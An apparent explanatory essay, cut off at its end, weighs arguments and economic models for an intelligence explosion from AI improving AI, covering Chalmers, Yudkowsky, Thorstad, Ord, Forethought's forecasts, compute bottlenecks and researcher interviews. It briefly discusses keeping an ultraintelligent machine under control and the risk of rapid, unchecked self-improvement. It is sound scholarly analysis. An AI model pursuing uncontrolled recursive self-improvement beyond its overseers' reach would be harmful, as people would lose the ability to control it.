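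By definition, the machine is better than people at everything, including design, so the remaining question is whether anyone will build it. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good replied, without giving evidence, that if engineers could build such a machine at all, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent.

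### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
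3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, or a little longer.

Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought that if the process stopped, the most likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to continue it.

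Chalmers had two arguments for human-level AI. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a serious problem with the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on such a planet, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In a second article, *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

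The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate simulation is only a closer copy of the same brain. Chalmers answers that programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement, and that a simulated brain would help researchers find an extendible method. This is fairly convincing, especially as today's AI comes from machine learning and not from copying brains.

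The step from AI+ to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead start at 10% and halve with each generation, every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

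Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on this thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. If a "superteacher" could outdo all existing teachers, including at teaching teachers, there ought to be a teaching explosion. There has not been one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains have limits. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different, and the usual explanation is that AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons.

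### Returns on cognitive investment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the same problem as one of investment. An AI puts cognitive work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these let it do more cognitive work. The outcome depends on how much it gets back and how soon it can reinvest.

His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is most useful for understanding the timing. The first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, so 10,000 neutrons led on average to 10,006 more. Its intensity doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had produced the same factor alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of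 a second. An AI's gains from rewriting its own code would be like the prompt neutrons, and its gains from building a chip factory would be like the delayed ones.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each extra unit of improvement takes exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 3 (the logarithm of 1,000 to base 10), then putting those 3 units back into the work raises the total to only about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns quickly, without waiting for new factories, until it is far better than people at solving problems.

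He expects the explosion, partly because human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is hard to quantify, and two steps are weak evidence of a trend. His better argument is that people have never been able to reinvest what they learn in larger or faster brains, so the steady growth of human economies may be a poor guide to what minds that can do so would achieve.

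His illustration has held up less well. In it, an AI that has already greatly improved itself becomes able to predict protein structures and uses this ability to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but it was a specialised program that did not redesign itself, and no molecular factories followed.

### Objections to proportionate gains

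The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, and that there is no general intelligence an engineer could increase. If he is right, neither "10% more intelligent" nor the proportionality thesis has a clear meaning.

Chalmers had already anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better programmers. Any ability that rises along with programming will then explode too. The argument survives the objection, but its conclusion is narrower, because a series of ever better programming systems might improve science without improving political judgement or happiness. Chalmers thought it an open question how closely such abilities would be correlated, though he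 added that even a system without a given ability might be good at designing other systems that had it.

A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites research showing that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 even though their research became about 18 times less productive. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

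The chip figures also suggest a reply. Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. This took far more research effort, but the human researchers who did the work did not become three million times faster or more numerous. Yudkowsky argues that almost any reasonable model of chip progress should predict a speed-up once AI running on those chips does the research. Whether the speed-up would feed on itself depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and settling that takes an equation and some data. Thorstad is right that harder ideas slow the process down, but that alone doesn't show that it would die out.

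One slow step can also hold back everything else. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work a thousandfold and cannot speed up the rest, the whole job goes only 9.9 times faster. Even a millionfold speedup of the same nine-tenths would leave the whole job less than ten times faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) applies this to experiments. In its simulations, a perfect judge of which idea to test next finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were fast and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, so the simulations illustrate the objection more than they support it. Still, it is hard to see how intelligence alone could make cells divide or materials age faster.

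Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely escapes this problem, and AI research is mostly digital. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI would pursue whichever improvements came quickest. An improvement of 0.1% an hour, if it continued, would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, so an AI that could get it from better code would have little reason to wait for new chips. He concedes that improvements to code would eventually reach a ceiling. AI research also has slow steps, since researchers test many ideas by training models on expensive chips that other projects also want. The objection is therefore strongest against an explosion in days and much weaker against one in years, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

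Physical limits must stop the process at some point. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions. Chalmers agrees that growth can't continue forever, but he would be surprised if evolution had stopped near the highest intelligence that physics allows. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of operations a second. Limits like Thorstad's could easily slow an intelligence explosion, but they are unlikely to end it at the human level.

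The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea that a single mind could advance far faster than everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated this at length, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson holds that progress depends on knowledge and work spread across billions of people, that no single machine could contribute more than a tiny fraction of it, and that AI would speed up the whole economy together. Chollet likewise thinks that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, not in individual brains.

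Yudkowsky replied that better minds matter more than additional ones. No number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output, he argued, and Hanson's models add more minds of human quality but leave out the gains from larger, faster or better-designed ones. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. Hanson's objection makes it less likely that one project would overtake the rest of the world. It is a much weaker argument against rapid progress in general, and Hanson himself predicted that after the next great economic transition, the world economy would double in a year or less, compared with about 15 years when Yudkowsky was writing.

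### Thorstad on what the explosion must assume

Thorstad weighs these difficulties together against the growth that the singularity hypothesis requires. As he defines it, the general intelligence of self-improving machines must grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such growth is so rare that we should give the hypothesis little credence without extraordinary evidence. He adds that it would have to last through a huge increase in intelligence, while most fast growth soon flattens out.

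This is a strong case against an intelligence explosion within months. It is weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Thorstad treats a thousandfold increase in 20 years as too slow, but it would fit Chalmers's timetable.

Besides pointing to harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

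Some of this depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had noticed that, more generally, if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad can reasonably reply that supporters chose to talk about intelligence multiplying, so they should provide a scale on which that means something.

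Chalmers defends proportionality by arguing that the small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to the large difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it cannot show that returns stay high for many generations. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Both objections succeed and leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

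Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to stay low, partly because engineers could quickly improve the first simulated brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of these may happen, but sees no reason to think the gains would continue as far as superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might reach a level at which it could improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hypothesis.

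The hyperbolic curve comes from the further assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. To support it, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad's best point is probably that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously, so the history of chips, which Bostrom himself uses as evidence, suggests that recalcitrance was increasing.

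Thorstad invited supporters to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and said no plausible one had appeared. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Several researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) pointed to this measure's exponential growth. That growth meets the challenge as Thorstad put it, but it doesn't show that intelligence keeps pace with computing power, because companies were also using much more computing power each year.

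He also suggested that software might already be close to the best achievable. This is hard to believe, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI score fell 13-fold a year. The cost of computing has fallen far more slowly, so cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that drop. Price competition may explain some more, but better software must have contributed a lot. The evidence so far bears less on his claim that returns will eventually diminish, since he would expect a few years of fast progress at the start.

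### If every premise holds

If all of Chalmers's premises are true and no defeater intervenes, machines will eventually be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but this conclusion doesn't include a date. The limits of centuries and decades are Chalmers's estimates, and proportionality by itself doesn't determine how long a generation takes. In the example above, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations, which would take less than a year at one week per generation or 98 years at two years per generation.

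It also doesn't follow that the result would be beneficial. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before this condition. Good half-jokingly valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but noted that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion could end disease and poverty or destroy the human race, and he declined to say whether it would be good or bad overall.

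### Interviews with AI researchers

The argument worries many of the people now building AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reasons were that it would amplify every other risk and that institutions would not be able to keep up.

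Only 25 of the 182 people the researchers invited (14%) took part, and those who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through referrals and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus, and their 80% figure cannot be generalised to all AI researchers.

The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out false. But believers in explosive growth are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too, and one interviewee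 said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from evidence and how much from the influence of the people each group works with.

People can also worry about automated research without expecting an explosion. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 must have both named automated research as a risk and expressed such doubts. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas, and that picking out the good ones would be the slow step.

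## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published one of the simplest models of machines speeding up their own development. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the research that keeps them doubling. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so in the model computers become infinitely fast at the end of year four.

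Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because new chips take that long to make and test. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but every later one takes three months. At the end of year four, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they get 16 times faster every year. By year ten they are more than 500 million times as fast, but their speed never becomes infinite.

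The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits Moravec with a more general version, in which speed doesn't have to double with each generation. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor. If speed grows in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, then a thousand generations take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations take a total of 3.3 years.

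### The growth equation

Solomonoff assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which has not been true of chips. Economists allow for this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In models of AI research, A is the efficiency of AI software, for example the number of AI workers of a given quality that a company can run on its chips. A′ is the speed at which A grows, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

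The parameter λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52% faster, not 100%, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The parameter β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency, A, cuts its percentage growth rate by 29%. To keep that rate steady, a company would need 78% more research labour for each doubling.

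Human researchers can't multiply that fast for long, but AI researchers might. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the company's computing power, C, times the efficiency of its software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

A′ = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This has the same form as Sandberg's equation for exponential and hyperbolic growth. Call the exponent p, so p = 1 + λ − β. If C is constant and p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Researchers more often quote r, which equals λ divided by β and is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both p and r cross 1 at the same point, where λ equals β. (The letters vary, and Ord writes r for the exponent.)

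With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, p is 1.1 and r is 1.2. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour supply, but the next doubling requires only 78% more labour to keep the same pace, so progress speeds up. Each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two higher values of β, assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
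| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
| Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| Time to become a million times as efficient | 11 months | 20 months | 3.5 years |
| Time to become infinitely efficient | 15 months | never | never |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but it has little effect on the time needed for the first thousandfold gain, which is 14 months even when progress is slowing down. That time depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes, so a year of very fast progress is possible even if r is a bit below 1.

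The equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not its quality. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and suggests that it may give a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the model may also overestimate progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If an AI cannot do some research tasks, running more copies of it will not get them done. The paper's own model therefore has a separate variable for the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

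### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both at about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. The other estimates it lists for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all software improvements together. If research effort triples every year in each case, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

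Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The median starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted it:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI
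- up to 4, for improvements that developers make after the main training run
- down to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing
- down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get bigger machines with easy improvements to find
- down to 1.2, because people and earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries

These adjustments are all reasonable, but they are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled the figure to allow for better capabilities, although small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by 1.7. Using 1.7 would lower the final figure from 1.2 to about 1.

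In an earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson found that software efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which would put r above 1. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise. They seem to be right, and nobody knows whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

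### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed and nobody stops to check for safety or legal problems. The main inputs are:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
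| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. This gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They also estimated a 40% chance of at least three years of progress within four months.

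Much of the one-year result comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. With computing power fixed, three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. They put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32, and the chance that it is greater than six is also about 60%. The one-year result would therefore be about the same if progress jumped once and never accelerated again. Acceleration matters more for shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up, and the chance that the initial jump is that large is only about 20%.

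The initial speed-up comes mostly from expert opinion. When five AI researchers estimated the total speed-up directly, their answers implied software progress 10 times as fast. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple version of the growth equation gave a speed-up of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious.

The room for improvement is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training such an AI would take about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain. They then list reasons why learning could be far more efficient than in humans, such as better teaching material, and guess a factor for each. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth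 of the way to that limit (measured in doublings), so in the median case progress soon stops accelerating and starts to slow. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Loops through chips and the economy

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips and helping to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. The figure is 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips. These are judgements, but they suggest a trade-off, because the loops most likely to keep accelerating also take the longest to complete each cycle.

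Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops in a single model. In the technological loop, research in one field helps research in others. For example, better chips let companies run more AI researchers, who then improve both chips and software. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if r is below 1 for software alone.

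Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere. It reached a singularity within six years. In their column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they add that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services.

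These thresholds are low partly because of the simplifying assumption that plentiful work on automated tasks can always make up for scarce work on the others. Under this assumption, if AI takes over half the tasks in a business and does a million times as much of them, output rises a thousandfold. If the business instead needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, output doesn't rise at all. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important and show that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them, but the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out. They also warn that an explosion could take many decades when the loops are only just strong enough. The six-year figure is therefore better read as an illustration than a forecast.

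### Generation time

All these growth equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped researchers find the next. In practice, AI developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute, and Ord shows that this changes the mathematics. He calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, and proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

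- the generation times, added together, have a finite total
- the gains in A, added together, have no limit

The proof depends on how many generations can finish before a given date. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the total is finite, infinitely many generations finish within that time, and A passes every level as long as the gains add up without limit.

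If the generation time shrinks too slowly, A never becomes infinite, however large the gain in each generation. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the generation number, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In another, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. A then becomes infinite at a finite date, even though each generation adds less than the last.

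In the usual equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's result adds a large category in between, where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. He finds a few continuous equations that behave this way too. Kurzweil preferred one of them because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. With separate generations, this kind of growth is the default, because it happens whenever efficiency gains grow more than in proportion to A but developers can't shrink the generation time to zero.

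The table gives the total gain in efficiency for different generation times in the example with r = 1.2, assuming that each generation of AI works at a fixed level of ability until its successor is ready.

| Generation time | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous improvement) | 12 million times | infinite since month 15 |
| 1 month | 2,900 times | 31 billion times |
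| 3 months | 130 times | 92,000 times |
| 6 months | 29 times | 1,500 times |

Any fixed generation time removes the asymptote. If the generation time is one month, this hardly matters, because a 31-billion-fold gain is more than enough to far surpass human researchers. If it is six months, the first year's gain is about 400,000 times smaller than the continuous equation implies. Forecasting the next two years therefore requires knowing the generation time at least as much as r. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

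Ord doubts that the generation time, the time it takes to develop each new generation of AI, can get close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick changes improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out. Ord finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI was shortening the generation time, then exponential at a very high rate once that time stopped falling, and finally level off as AI reached its limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that when research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits progress.

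Ord's result undermines precise dates for a mathematical singularity, including the 15 months above and the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. It also means that rising growth rates are weak evidence of an approaching asymptote. If AI capabilities grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, they would never become infinite.

The result weakens forecasts of a fast but finite explosion much less. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous enough if it made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. The result also doesn't rule out Davidson and Houlden's forecast, since their model has a ceiling and never reaches infinity. They tried a version in which companies have to retrain each new AI from scratch, and the results hardly changed. But that version lets training runs get shorter whenever progress speeds up, so it doesn't test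 what would happen if training runs reached a minimum length. Forethought defends this assumption by noting that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. Ord accepts that such gains are possible, but expects them to run out.

### The compute bottleneck

AI research also needs chips for its experiments. If AI supplies a hundred times as much research labour but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments of a given size. Whether the extra labour helps depends on how easily it can replace experiments, for example by choosing better what to test or running more small trials.

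Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that one input can easily replace the other, and zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Here is how much total research effort rises at different elasticities if chips stay fixed and the two inputs start out equally important:

| Elasticity of substitution | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
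|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes an elasticity of 1. Below 1, a company's chips limit how much research it can do, however many AI researchers it has. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that in this case software alone could produce an explosion only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

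One study tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff, using staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that computing power and staff can easily replace each other.

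But these companies' models also grew. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

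These estimates support opposite conclusions, and neither is reliable. They come from only 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results, but a change in the true ratio over time could, especially for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive.

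Other evidence gives some support to the bottleneck. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If better algorithms help only when there is more computing power to run them, AI researchers with a fixed set of chips would soon stop making progress. But companies may have found improvements for large models because they expected to build large models, and they might look for different ones if their supply of chips stopped growing.

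Progress could also be fast despite a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson finds that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would still speed up software progress about 30 times. That limit would stop an explosion from continuing indefinitely, but it is close to the top of the range for the initial speed-up in his forecast with Houlden. The elasticity would have to be much lower to rule out a very fast year. At 0.5, unlimited AI labour could only double research effort.

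### Too many researchers at once

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has a different objection, which would apply even if chips were plentiful. The growth equation uses the same λ however many researchers there are. With λ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would make progress 250,000 times faster, and adding more would speed it up without limit. Trammell argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing, each dependent on the one before.

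He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research a company can usefully do at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology improves, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r greater than 1 is then necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion based on software alone.

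AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. This experiment would be much more informative than another estimate from the history of human research teams.

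### How strong the loop is now

Most of these models start when AI already does all the research, but a partly automated loop could also sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is today using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A gain of one point on the index takes roughly 15% more training efficiency. If r is 1, acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

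Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it is getting stronger. But their threshold depends heavily on r. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, and research effort threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that the engineers' answers imply. Research effort may now be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again.

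## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's engineers may well have been four times as productive with AI, but its models would not necessarily have improved four times as fast. Finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research requires measuring both how fast AI systems are improving compared with some earlier period and how much of any change AI caused.

The pace of AI progress is hard to measure because there is no good scale for AI ability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra warmth, while no measure of AI ability has equal units like this. If a model's score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress may have doubled, or the test may have many questions just above the level that models had reached.

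AI research can also speed up because companies hire more people, buy more chips or have a good year for ideas. Measuring how much AI contributes requires a comparison with the same research done without AI.

### METR's trials with software developers

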